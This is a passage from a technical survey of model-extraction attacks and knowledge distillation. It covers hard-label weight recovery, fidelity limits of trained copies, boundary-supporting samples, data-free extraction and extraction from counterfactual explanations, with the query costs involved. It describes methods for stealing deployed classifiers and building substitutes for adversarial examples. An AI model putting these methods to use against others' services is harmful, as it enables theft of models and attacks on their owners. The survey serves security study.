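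Ito and colleagues then extracted complete trained networks from hard labels alone. The targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified digits or small pictures of clothing. The attack recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs, and the copies agreed with their targets on 98.48% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise test inputs. A neuron that is almost always off for noise might matter for pictures, so fidelity on real digits or clothing could be different.

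An updated version of the 2024 paper had already described a complete hard-label extraction, but the network was artificial. It had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and its designers had chosen the weights to make each neuron's active side easier to find, instead of training the network on data. The table lists the largest networks extracted so far.

| Attack | Target network | What the attack recovered | Hard labels only? |
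|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 hidden layers, 832 neurons | all 935,370 parameters | no |
| 2024, updated | 3 hidden layers of 32, artificial | the whole network | yes |
| August 2026 | 4 hidden layers, 832 neurons | weights of the first layer and of 238 of 256 neurons in the second | no |
| August 2026 | 4 hidden layers of 64 | weights of two layers and 26 neurons | yes |
| August 2026 | LeNet-5 | both convolutional layers | yes |
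| September 2026 | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 | all neurons except those rarely or never active | yes |

Attacks that use only hard labels are still very expensive. In the September experiments, each bend took about 265,000 queries, largely because measuring the boundary's direction on both sides requires more than 1,500 bisections when the input has 784 pixels. The networks with four hidden layers took about 5.3 billion queries each, and those with six took about 106 billion. At the $0.10 per 1,000 predictions that Amazon charged in 2016, those queries would cost roughly $530,000 and $10.6 million per network, even though the networks have only about 14,000 parameters.

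## Why training on a model's outputs rarely gives an exact copy

Training a copy usually takes far fewer queries than recovering a large network's weights, but the copy rarely makes exactly the same decisions as the target model. The two can differ even when they have the same architecture and training data. Security researchers reported this in 2019 as a limit on extraction, and distillation researchers reported it in 2021 as a puzzle about student and teacher models, without citing the earlier paper.

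### Randomness in training

Training a neural network involves chance. The weights start at random values, and the examples arrive in random batches. A graphics processor may also add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. Over thousands of training steps, these small differences can lead to different decisions.

Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures on which they had tested extraction. They labelled a set of images with a target model and trained ten copies on those labels for each setting. In some settings they fixed the starting weights, the order of the batches or both. The base accuracy was 90%. They made the adversarial examples on the target model by shifting pixels by up to about a tenth of their range.

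| Inputs | Both fixed | Only batch order fixed | Only starting weights fixed | Neither fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Uniformly random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

With both sources of randomness fixed, only variation from the hardware remained, yet fidelity on test images rose by just 0.3 percentage points. Fixing only one source didn't improve fidelity.

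Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the target model's exact training set could not exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%. The experiment establishes a weaker limit, because its percentages measure how often the trained models agreed with each other. Two copies that disagree on an image cannot both match the target, so if they disagree on 6.3% of images, their average rate of disagreement with the target must be at least 3.15%. Direct recovery avoids this problem because it calculates the target's weights instead of training new ones.

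For someone who wants a working classifier, 93.7% agreement with the target model is good enough. On 1,000 pictures, the copy would give a different answer for 63, and some of those answers would correct the target's mistakes. The copy's accuracy can be at most 6.3 points below the target's, and the gap will usually be much smaller because corrections and new mistakes partly cancel out.

The 73.6% agreement on adversarial examples is more relevant to someone who wants a substitute model. The models gave different classes to about one adversarial example in four. An attack can still work when the models disagree, because the target may assign a different wrong class. Papernot and colleagues' attacks often succeeded even with quite inaccurate substitutes. An attacker who can try many images can accept some failures, but one who needs a particular image to receive a particular class has to check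 the result on the target model.

The 65.7% on random pixels matters to neither of them, only to someone who needs functional equivalence.

### Students that could match their teachers but don't

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem using *self-distillation*, in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher. A perfect copy is therefore possible, because a student with the teacher's weights would match it exactly. They dropped the correct labels from the distillation loss, so the students learned only from the teacher's probabilities.

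They started with an easy case. They trained the small network LeNet-5 on only 200 handwritten digits so that it would make plenty of mistakes, and this teacher was about 85% accurate. They then distilled it into a student with the same architecture, using the 60,000 MNIST digits and up to 697,932 further images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits. It must have reproduced at least 14 out of every 15 of the teacher's mistakes, which two unrelated networks would be very unlikely to do. So training can produce a nearly exact copy, and the limit on Fashion-MNIST doesn't apply to every classifier.

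The same method worked much less well on harder tasks. The table includes results for ResNet-56 (a 56-layer convolutional network), VGG-16 (an older design) and a network that judges whether film reviews are positive.

| Task | Teacher | Student | Agreement on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | LeNet-5 | LeNet-5 | over 99% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | ResNet-56 | ResNet-56 | below 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | ensemble of five ResNet-56 | ResNet-56 | at most 86% |
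| CIFAR-100 photographs | ensemble of five VGG-16 | VGG-16 | at most 85% |
| Film reviews | one text network | same architecture | 86.5% |
| Film reviews | ensemble of five text networks | one text network | 90.8% |

On ImageNet, agreement was again between 80% and 90%. Students matched ensembles more closely than they matched single networks. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging several networks smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes, which may make them easier to reproduce.

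### How much of the agreement comes from copying

Two accurate classifiers often agree even if neither is a copy of the other. To separate copying from accuracy, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student in the same way but with a different, independently trained teacher, then compared both students with the first teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from both models being accurate. On CIFAR-100, students of unrelated teachers often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so an agreement of 86% greatly overstates how much the student copied. The Fashion-MNIST experiment had no such control, although Jagielski and colleagues warn readers to compare the fidelity on test images with the 90% base accuracy.

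*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) is a much larger study with controls, covering more than 4,000 models for images, sound and text. One control was a network trained only on the correct labels, with the same initial weights as the teacher but a different data order. The results below are for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, and for students that learned mainly from the teacher's probabilities.

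| How the teacher was trained | Teacher's accuracy on its training images | Control's disagreement with teacher | Student's disagreement with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| On ordinary images | 99.98% | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| On randomly altered images | 84.0% | 19.6% | 13.6% |

Distillation from the ordinary teacher had almost no effect on agreement between student and teacher. The teacher had nearly memorised its training images, so the probabilities it gave for them were close to hard labels. Its student therefore learned almost the same thing as a network trained on the labels. The other teacher's probabilities differed more from the labels, and its student copied it more closely.

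Most of that extra copying involved the teacher's mistakes. Agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher got wrong, far more than on images it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety concern, because a student may inherit harmful errors. Successful copying should also produce this pattern. Any good classifier will agree with the teacher on most images the teacher gets right, so a copy can differ most from an unrelated model on the images the teacher gets wrong.

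Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) give a more recent example from particle physics in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* They distilled classifiers that predict whether a spray of particles came from a top quark. They trained five kinds of student with each of six teachers and found that students reproduced even mistakes that only their own teacher made, which accuracy alone can't explain.

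### Capacity, data and optimisation

Stanton and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the low agreement. The main cause is not that the student is too small to represent the teacher's function, because agreement is also low in self-distillation, where the two networks are the same size. Doubling the depth of students that learned from ensembles raised agreement by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

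The student may instead have been trained on too few inputs, or the wrong ones, to learn how the teacher behaves elsewhere. The researchers tried rotating the training images, changing their colours, blending pairs of them and adding generated images. For a student of a five-network ensemble, blending pairs at temperature 4 gave the highest agreement, the 86% in the table. Simple flips and crops at the same temperature gave 84.5%. Random noise and unrelated photographs reduced agreement.

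"Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?" tests whether the student needs images that the teacher hasn't trained on. Teachers were trained on one half of CIFAR-100, then distilled on the same half, the other half or both. Students trained on the new half matched the teacher more closely but were less accurate than students trained on the old half. The best agreement was still only about 85%.

The remaining explanation is *optimisation*, the search for weights that make the loss small. If this search fails, a student will disagree with its teacher even on the images it trained on. To test this, the researchers used ResNet-20, a smaller network, as both teacher and student. They first replaced batch normalisation, a standard component, because it stores statistics during training that can make two networks with identical weights give different answers.

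After 300 epochs (passes through the data), the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of its own training images. After 5,000 epochs, agreement was 83.3%, with only about two points of the gain coming after the first 1,000. Even if that slower rate held, perfect agreement would take more than 30,000 further epochs. Adam, a different optimisation method, gave lower agreement.

A student can do much better if it starts near the teacher's weights. Let $\theta_t$ be the teacher's final weights and $\theta_r$ a set of random ones. The researchers started the student at

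$$\theta_s = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r,$$

so that $\lambda = 0$ is an ordinary random start and $\lambda = 1$ is the finished teacher. For values of $\lambda$ up to 0.25, training ended with a student that disagreed with the teacher substantially. At 0.375, agreement suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

Training changes a student's weights in small steps that lower the loss. A student that starts far from the teacher's weights settles in a local minimum, where no small step lowers the loss further but the loss is still higher than at the teacher's weights. Reordering a network's neurons leaves its function unchanged, so an enormous number of weight settings would copy the teacher perfectly, but training from a random start still failed to reach any of them.

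Starting the copy from the teacher's initial weights didn't help. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start. A developer can therefore get a near-perfect copy only by starting partway towards the teacher's finished weights, and an outsider who had those weights wouldn't need to train a copy.

Stanton and colleagues call optimisation the root cause of low fidelity. Their evidence is strong for ResNet-20, but data must matter too, because ResNet-56 students trained with only flips and crops matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training images and still disagreed with them on many test images. More varied images are needed to determine the teacher's behaviour, and adding them improved agreement on test data, but they also made the teacher harder to match during training. When the researchers combined rotations, flips and colour changes, self-distilled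 students matched the teacher on only 60% of the altered training images.

### How students beat their teachers

In 2018, Furlanello and colleagues found that self-distilled students can be more accurate than their teachers. Lanzillotta and colleagues report that the gain was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-100. A perfect copy would have the same accuracy as its teacher, so a more accurate student must have failed to copy some of the teacher's decisions.

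A gain of 1.3 points requires the two models to disagree on at least 1.3% of inputs, but the ResNet-20 students differed from their teachers on about 23% of test images. Most of that disagreement can't have improved overall accuracy. Either new mistakes cancelled out the student's corrections, or the student replaced one wrong answer with another.

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, all five kinds of student were also better than the weakest teacher at telling top-quark jets from other jets, though that teacher had about ten times as many parameters. They attribute this to the students also learning from the correct labels, while the teacher's soft labels protected them against overfitting. The correct labels can't be the whole explanation, since some of Stanton and colleagues' students beat their teachers without them.

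### Does higher fidelity make a student more accurate?

In Stanton and colleagues' self-distillation experiments, adding artificial images made the student match its teacher more closely but reduced the student's accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, the same change slightly improved both fidelity and accuracy. The ensemble was much more accurate than the student, so imitating it more closely usually made the student more accurate. But even with ensembles, the students with the highest fidelity weren't always the most accurate.

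Lanzillotta and colleagues revised this account by measuring how much distillation, compared with training on labels, improved accuracy and agreement with the teacher in their students trained on limited data. The two gains were strongly correlated across several datasets, although agreement never reached 100%. They suggest that matching the teacher may drive the accuracy gain on small datasets.

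The correlation between agreement and accuracy is partly arithmetic. A teacher trained on all of CIFAR-100 is about 74% accurate, and a student trained on the labels of a tenth of the images is about 35% accurate. They must disagree on at least 39% of inputs, so their agreement can't exceed 61%. Distillation raises the student's accuracy to about 61%, which raises that limit to about 87%. Any other method that made the student this accurate would probably also make it agree more with the teacher, so the correlation doesn't prove that imitation caused the improvement. It does fit the results with ensembles, where copying helped because the teacher was much better than the student.

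When teacher and student have the same data, a student may gain accuracy without copying anything from the teacher. For some students, Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which contain no information about the image. In the TinyImageNet experiment with altered images, the best of these students were 65.7% accurate, compared with 64.4% for the best distilled ones. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, however, Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distillation helped more than label smoothing, which is nearly the same as training with equal probabilities. The TinyImageNet comparison may have been unfair to distillation, because Mason-Williams and colleagues kept the temperature at 1, whereas Lanzillotta and colleagues tuned it for each dataset.

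Language models show an even weaker link between fidelity and performance. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. On all six sets of mathematics problems, students' performance correlated negatively with how often they gave the same final answer as their teachers. The correlation was statistically significant on two sets, and the stronger of these was −0.63. On eight sets of common-sense questions, it was weak and not significant. Similarity between the written reasoning of student and teacher didn't predict performance either.

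These correlations combine students of different sizes, and agreement was lower for larger students, so size may account for some of the negative values. The teacher's outputs did matter, since adding strong random noise to them cut one student's mathematics score from 55.87% to 5.85%. A student can therefore depend heavily on its teacher's outputs without reproducing the teacher's answers.

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) makes the similar theoretical point that a student's error measured against its teacher can fall while its error on the actual task does not. The evidence suggests that fidelity to the teacher improves accuracy when the teacher has learned much more than the student could alone, and the benefit shrinks or disappears when they are evenly matched.

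### Whether patience closes the gap

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) argued in *Knowledge Distillation: A Good Teacher Is Patient and Consistent* that distillation should try to match the teacher's function, which requires showing both models exactly the same version of each image and training for much longer than usual. They distilled a large image classifier with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet into the smaller ResNet-50. The table shows the student's accuracy.

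| Training method | 90 epochs | 300 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 76.59% | 78.08% | 78.15% | 76.59% | – |
| Teacher's probabilities, computed once per image | 76.45% | 77.76% | 78.11% | 77.56% | 76.95% |
| Function matching | 78.00% | 80.30% | 81.54% | 82.18% | 82.31% |

In function matching, the teacher and student are given the same crop of each image, and pairs of images are also blended. The other two methods got worse with very long training, but function matching kept improving and came within 0.7 points of the teacher's accuracy. This shows that 300 epochs can be far too few.

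Beyer and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether the student became a close copy. The teacher was wrong on 17.0% of images and the student on 17.7%. They would agree on about 99% of images if they made almost all the same mistakes, but on only 65% if they never got the same image wrong. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that a student's score shouldn't be the default evidence that distillation worked, because a student can keep the teacher's score and lose other properties of the teacher.

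Stanton and colleagues measured agreement between student and teacher, and tested many of the same techniques, including identical images for both models, blended pairs of images and long training. These improved accuracy, but large differences between student and teacher remained. They didn't repeat the 9,600-epoch ImageNet run, so how closely that student matched its teacher is unknown. Their ResNet-20 results make it unlikely that long training alone would produce an exact copy.

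More fresh data doesn't guarantee an exact copy either. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which act as classifiers when they choose the next token (a word or word fragment) from a fixed vocabulary. Their student models had up to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. With enough data, students distilled from a well-chosen teacher performed as well as models trained the ordinary way, and students distilled from other teachers performed worse.

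Busbridge and colleagues note that this seems to contradict the case for patient distillation, and they are unsure why. One difference is that Beyer and colleagues repeated a limited set of images many times, while the language models were rarely trained on the same text twice. Patient distillation may therefore help partly by reducing overfitting, which is less of a problem when the data rarely repeat.

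In every case that Busbridge and colleagues tested, the student matched the teacher's probabilities less closely as the teacher improved. Beyond a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student. The researchers attribute this to a gap in learning ability between teacher and student, which depends on both the student's size and how well it can be trained. If the student is too small to represent the teacher's function, more data can't close the gap completely.

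## Methods that combine the routes

More varied training images bring a student closer to its teacher, and boundary-learning offers a way to choose which images to add. Papernot and colleagues combined two of the routes in 2016, when they trained a substitute on a target model's labels and used the substitute's gradients to choose new queries. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to ordinary distillation in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*. They moved training images to just beyond the teacher's decision boundary and added these *boundary supporting samples* to the student's training data.

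### Moving an image across the boundary

The search starts from an image that the teacher assigns to some class $b$. The developer picks another class $k$ and measures the gap between the teacher's scores for the two classes:

$$L_k(x) = f_b(x) - f_k(x)$$

The gap is positive on the original side of the boundary, zero where the two classes tie and negative beyond it. Each step moves the image in the direction that closes the gap fastest:

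$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\bigl(L_k(x_i) + \varepsilon\bigr)\,\frac{\nabla L_k(x_i)}{\lVert \nabla L_k(x_i) \rVert}$$

The steps get shorter as the gap closes, so the image doesn't overshoot by much. The small constant $\varepsilon$ carries it over the boundary.

For the two-input classifier, the gap is the score $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$. Starting from (2, 1) with $\eta = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gap falls from 2 to 0.59, then 0.13, then −0.03. The search stops at (1.19, 1.41), just across the line. Without $\varepsilon$, each step would remove about two-thirds of the remaining gap, so the point would never cross the line.

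Heo and colleagues discarded an image if the teacher assigned it to a third class along the way or if it hadn't crossed the boundary after ten steps. They chose class $k$ at random, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes. The car photograph from the distillation example would move towards "garbage truck" 88% of the time and towards "carrot" 12% of the time, so the student learns most about the boundary between classes that are easy to confuse.

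The student's loss adds a third term to the usual two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distillation}} + \beta\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^{(T)}(\mathring{x})\,\log q_i^{(T)}(\mathring{x})\right)$$

Here $\mathring{x}$ is the boundary sample, and $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for it at temperature 3. The weight $\beta$ started at 2 and fell to zero three-quarters of the way through training, because students ended up less accurate if the boundary term stayed in until the end.

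### Measuring how similar two boundaries are

Fidelity doesn't measure how far an input is from each model's boundary, or in which direction the boundary lies. Heo and colleagues proposed two measures that do. For each image and each other class, let $v_t$ be the shift that carries the image across the teacher's boundary and $v_s$ the shift that carries it across the student's. The measures are averages over all images and classes:

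$$\text{MagSim} = \text{average of } \frac{\min(\lVert v_t\rVert, \lVert v_s\rVert)}{\max(\lVert v_t\rVert, \lVert v_s\rVert)}, \qquad \text{AngSim} = \text{average of } \frac{v_t \cdot v_s}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_s\rVert}$$

MagSim compares the distances from a point to two classifiers' boundaries, and AngSim compares the directions. From (2, 1), the shortest shift to the two-input classifier's boundary is (−0.8, 0.4). A copy with the score $2x_1 - x_2 - 1.2$ has a parallel boundary slightly closer to this point, so its MagSim is 0.9 and its AngSim is 1. A copy with the score $2x_1 + x_2 - 3$ has its boundary at the right distance but in the wrong direction, so its MagSim is 1 and its AngSim is 0.6. An adversarial example designed on the second copy would probably fail to transfer to the original classifier.

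On CIFAR-10, ordinary distillation mainly brought the student's distances closer to the teacher's. Boundary samples improved the match in both distance and direction, but the best average for direction was only about 0.25.

### How much a small gain shows

The teacher in these experiments was 92.55% accurate. The table gives the accuracy of three students of increasing depth, each averaged over ten training runs.

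| Student | Labels only | Ordinary distillation | With boundary samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 86.02% | 86.66% | 87.32% |
| ResNet-14 | 89.11% | 89.75% | 90.34% |
| ResNet-20 | 90.16% | 90.77% | 91.23% |

Adding boundary samples to ordinary distillation raised the smallest student's accuracy by 0.66 percentage points, which is 66 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. The gain is small but probably real, since it is an average over ten runs and the two larger students gained similar amounts.

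The 0.66-point gain also doesn't come just from training on more images. When Heo and colleagues replaced the boundary samples with images altered by random noise, accuracy was 86.73%, barely above ordinary distillation. Images altered by a standard one-step adversarial attack gave 87.06%. So about 0.4 points of the gain came from altering images in a direction that changes the teacher's output, and the remaining quarter of a point came from their method of moving images to the boundary.

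The method helped more when the student had less training data. It was less impressive on TinyImageNet, where the student reached 52.99% accuracy, compared with 52.35% for ordinary distillation. Two methods that also copied the teacher's hidden layers reached about 53.5%. Accuracy isn't fidelity, so these results don't establish that the student became a closer copy of the teacher, though the similarity measures suggest that it became slightly closer.

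This method needs gradients, which the teacher's owner can compute from the weights. An outsider would have to search for each boundary point by querying the teacher.

### Copying without natural data

Some developers have a teacher but not the data it was trained on, for example because the data are private. *Data-free distillation* creates artificial inputs instead. A common approach uses a *generator*, a network $G$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The student $S$ learns to match the teacher $T$ on the generated images, while the generator learns to produce images on which the two disagree:

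$$\min_S\,\max_G\ \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[D\bigl(T(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Once the student matches the teacher on one kind of image, training pushes the generator towards another kind.

Training the generator requires knowing how a change to each pixel would affect the disagreement, which depends on the teacher's gradients. A developer who has the teacher's weights can compute these gradients. Many networks also store, with their weights, averages of the features computed from their training data, so the developer can train the generator to produce images with similar averages.

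*Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2021) combined these techniques with a penalty for generating images that look alike. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 94.84% accuracy without real images, compared with 95.20% for the same network trained on the real, labelled images. Smaller students lost more accuracy, with one reaching 57.91% on CIFAR-100, compared with 65.31% with real data.

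Fang and colleagues also noted that the images on which teacher and student disagree most may be useless outliers. They therefore sought disagreement only on images that both models still placed in the same class, which keeps the generated images close to the decision boundary. Removing the search for disagreement altogether reduced a small student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.01% to 87.71%, but this test doesn't isolate the benefit of staying near the boundary.

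*Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) questions whether developers need data-free methods to compress a model. They usually have some images for testing the student, and could use a few of them for distillation. An outsider trying to copy the model is more likely to have no suitable data.

### Estimating the missing gradients

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) turned data-free distillation into an attack. The attacker sees the target model's probabilities but can't compute its gradients. However, the generator affects the disagreement between the target and the copy only through the image it produces, so the attacker can estimate the gradient for the pixels and calculate the rest from the generator's own weights. This leaves far fewer values to estimate, because a small colour photograph has only 3,072 pixel values, while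 a generator may have millions of parameters.

To estimate the gradient of a function $f$ at an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values, the attacker takes a small step $\epsilon$ in each of $m$ random directions $u_i$ of length one:

$$\nabla f(x) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{f(x+\epsilon u_i) - f(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

An estimate from one random direction is very crude. The two-input classifier's score has gradient (2, −1). If the random direction is (0.6, 0.8), the score rises at a rate of 0.4 and the estimate is (0.48, 0.64), which has the wrong sign for the second input. Following the estimate still raises the score, because a single-direction estimate always points in a direction of increasing score unless it is zero.

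Estimating the gradient along a single direction was enough. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction and 20 million with ten, because better estimates use up queries that could have trained the copy. The sign of the estimate still matters. When they reversed it at random half the time, accuracy never exceeded 20%.

The target model for CIFAR-10 was 95.5% accurate, and the copy reached 88.1% after 20 million queries. On photographs of house numbers, 2 million queries produced a copy with 95.2% accuracy, compared with the target's 96.2%. Queries of pure random noise gave a copy with 84% accuracy on the same task, which makes the 95.2% less remarkable.

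Natural images were also hard to beat as queries. Truong and colleagues queried the CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 photographs, which show different objects but come from the same larger collection, and trained a copy that reached 93.5% accuracy. Querying with images of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and with handwritten digits 37.2%. Data-free extraction is therefore most useful to an attacker who can't find anything resembling the training data.

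Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, calculated when the attack would save money. Paying people to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost between $2,000 and $2,400. At the higher figure, an attack that needs 20 million queries is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Amazon's 2016 price was just below this limit, and Google's was at least four times the limit. An attacker who already had 3,000 suitable photographs would break even at $0.80 per label.

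Shafran and colleagues conclude that people often exaggerate the threat of extraction. Their calculation assumes that anyone can collect the photographs for free, which is reasonable for cars and frogs but much less so for rare medical scans. Truong and colleagues argue that the most valuable models are often those trained on data that is hard to obtain.

### Replacing the target with a second copy

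Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, avoided estimating the gradients by training two copies at once. Their generator looks for images on which the copies disagree with each other. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the copies, then for any image

$$\lVert S_1(x) - S_2(x)\rVert \le \lVert S_1(x) - T(x)\rVert + \lVert S_2(x) - T(x)\rVert.$$

When the two copies disagree, at least one must also disagree with the target model. The attacker knows the weights of both copies, so it can compute exact gradients without querying the target. The weakness is that nothing steers the generator toward images on which both copies make the same mistake.

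With 20 million queries that returned probabilities, the two copies together reached 91.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about three points more than Truong and colleagues' method. With hard labels they reached 78.72%. The approach worked poorly with more classes. On CIFAR-100, where the target was 77.99% accurate, the copies reached 45.32% with probabilities and 9.77% with hard labels. The generator's loss does not make it cover all 100 classes.

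The copies nevertheless worked well as substitute models. Beetham and colleagues used them to make adversarial examples for the CIFAR-10 classifier, changing each pixel by at most 3/255 of its range. With their strongest attack, 91% of the examples made on the copy trained with probabilities succeeded against the target, compared with 55% of those made on a separate network trained on the real photographs without queries to the target. They attribute the difference to the millions of queries, which aligned the copy's gradients with the target's. Many generated images also lie near class boundaries, which probably helped.

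### Data-free copying in 2025 and 2026

The copy's accuracy rises and falls during the attack as the generated images change. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) point out in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* that an attacker with no real data can't tell which version of the copy is best. They trained the generator to change its output less abruptly, which made the copy's accuracy steadier.

An untrained generator also wastes queries because it starts by producing noise. Attackers can now use a public image generator instead. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attack that creates images with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and needs only 5,000 hard labels.

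In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) also search for Stable Diffusion images that the target model is uncertain about, then query slight variations of each to learn the shape of the nearby decision boundary. When the target returned probabilities, their copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier had a fidelity of 58.3% after 2,000 queries, 79.4% after 10,000 and 88.5% after 100,000.

Their comparison with older attacks is harder to trust. They report a fidelity of 87.8% for Truong and colleagues' method after 100,000 queries, whereas Truong and colleagues needed 20 million to reach an accuracy of 88.1%. Fidelity and accuracy are different measures, but that can hardly explain a 200-fold difference in queries. The attack is also not strictly "data-free", because it relies on Stable Diffusion, which learned from an enormous collection of real images.

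Distillation researchers have started working with only an outsider's access to the teacher. In *ZOPGA-KD*, Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026) distil a teacher using only its logits, and they class Truong and colleagues' attack as a distillation method. They create images without training a generator, by starting from smooth random patterns and using estimated gradients to alter each one until the teacher is 99.9% sure of its class. This is the opposite of looking for the boundary, although they also randomly distort the finished images during the student's training and query the teacher again.

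Creating 40,000 images and training a student on them took about 44 million queries, and the student reached 87.97% accuracy. With 200,000 images, accuracy rose to 91.32%, but creating the images took about 161 million queries and training took another 40 million. The table compares methods that copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 95% accuracy into a smaller network of the same family.

| Method | Access to the target model | Queries | Copy's accuracy |
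|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | weights | not limited | 94.84% |
| Truong and colleagues | probabilities | 20 million | 88.1% |
| Beetham and colleagues | probabilities | 20 million | 91.34% |
| Beetham and colleagues | hard labels | 20 million | 78.72% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | logits | 44 million | 87.97% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | logits | about 201 million | 91.32% |

Mukherjee and colleagues tested their student on real images after every pass through the data and reported its best accuracy. They note that this is standard practice, but it requires the real data that the method is supposed to work without.

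Some distillation methods need no search. *IDeaL* (2026) distils several teachers into one student using images such as fractals and layers of overlapping shapes, which are generated by fixed rules without any training on photographs.

### Explanations that reveal the boundary

Some services explain their decisions by returning gradients that indicate which parts of an input mattered. *MEGEX* (2021) describes data-free extraction from these services, in which the attacker does not need to estimate the gradients.

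A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $3,000 higher. The changed input lies on the decision boundary, so one explanation replaces a bisection search.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single counterfactual can determine the entire boundary of a linear classifier, however many inputs the classifier has. Suppose an attacker sends the two-input classifier the point (2, 1) and learns that the nearest point with the other class is (1.2, 1.4). The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the shift (−0.8, 0.4) is parallel to the weights, which must be in the ratio 2 to −1. The line also passes through (1.2, 1.4), so its equation is $2x_1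 - x_2 = 1$. One ordinary label reveals which side is positive. Bisection needed 25 labels to find the same line approximately.

In general, if $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the counterfactual and $N$ the norm that measures the distance between them, the attacker calculates

$$\hat w = \nabla N(x' - x), \qquad \hat b = -\hat w \cdot x'.$$

The boundary is the set of inputs where $\hat w \cdot x + \hat b = 0$. As with bisection, the scale of the weights remains unknown.

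The result requires a differentiable norm, such as ordinary Euclidean distance. All points within a given Euclidean distance of (2, 1) form a disc. If the disc grows until it touches the boundary, only one straight line can touch it at that point without cutting through it. If the service instead measures distance by adding up the changes to each input, the disc becomes a diamond whose corner touches the boundary at (1, 1). Many lines can touch the diamond at that corner without cutting through it, and one of them, the vertical line $x_1 = 1$, would produce the same explanation as the true boundary, so the attacker needs more queries.

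For norms of this second kind, Otto and colleagues describe a method that needs $d+1$ counterfactuals for a classifier with $d$ inputs, as long as the first point queried isn't on the boundary. They also consider *robust* counterfactuals, which lie a fixed margin beyond the boundary so that small later changes don't reverse the decision. With these, an attacker also needs an ordinary label for each counterfactual, which doubles the number of queries.

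These proofs assume that the service finds the exact nearest point, that inputs can take any value, and that the attacker knows the distance measure and any margin. Rounded answers or categorical inputs such as marital status would break these assumptions. With a curved boundary, an exact Euclidean counterfactual still gives one boundary point and, if the boundary is smooth there, its direction at that point, which HopSkipJump needs many queries to estimate. It doesn't show how the boundary curves elsewhere.

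### Distilling from counterfactuals

An attacker can copy a neural network by collecting many counterfactuals and training on them. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) sent random inputs to target networks with 16 hidden layers. For each input, they received a counterfactual and the target's probabilities for that counterfactual. They then used the counterfactuals as the transfer set to distill the target into a network with three hidden layers.

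On a set of credit records, this gave a fidelity of 82% with 50 queries. Ordinary supervised training on the counterfactuals needed 300 queries to do as well. Without counterfactuals, reaching 80% took more than 1,000 queries. Across the three datasets, adding distillation to training on counterfactuals raised fidelity by 2 to 6 percentage points, while adding counterfactuals to distillation raised it by up to 27 points. The figures for distillation are slightly optimistic, because the researchers tried several mixing weights for the loss and reported the highest fidelity.

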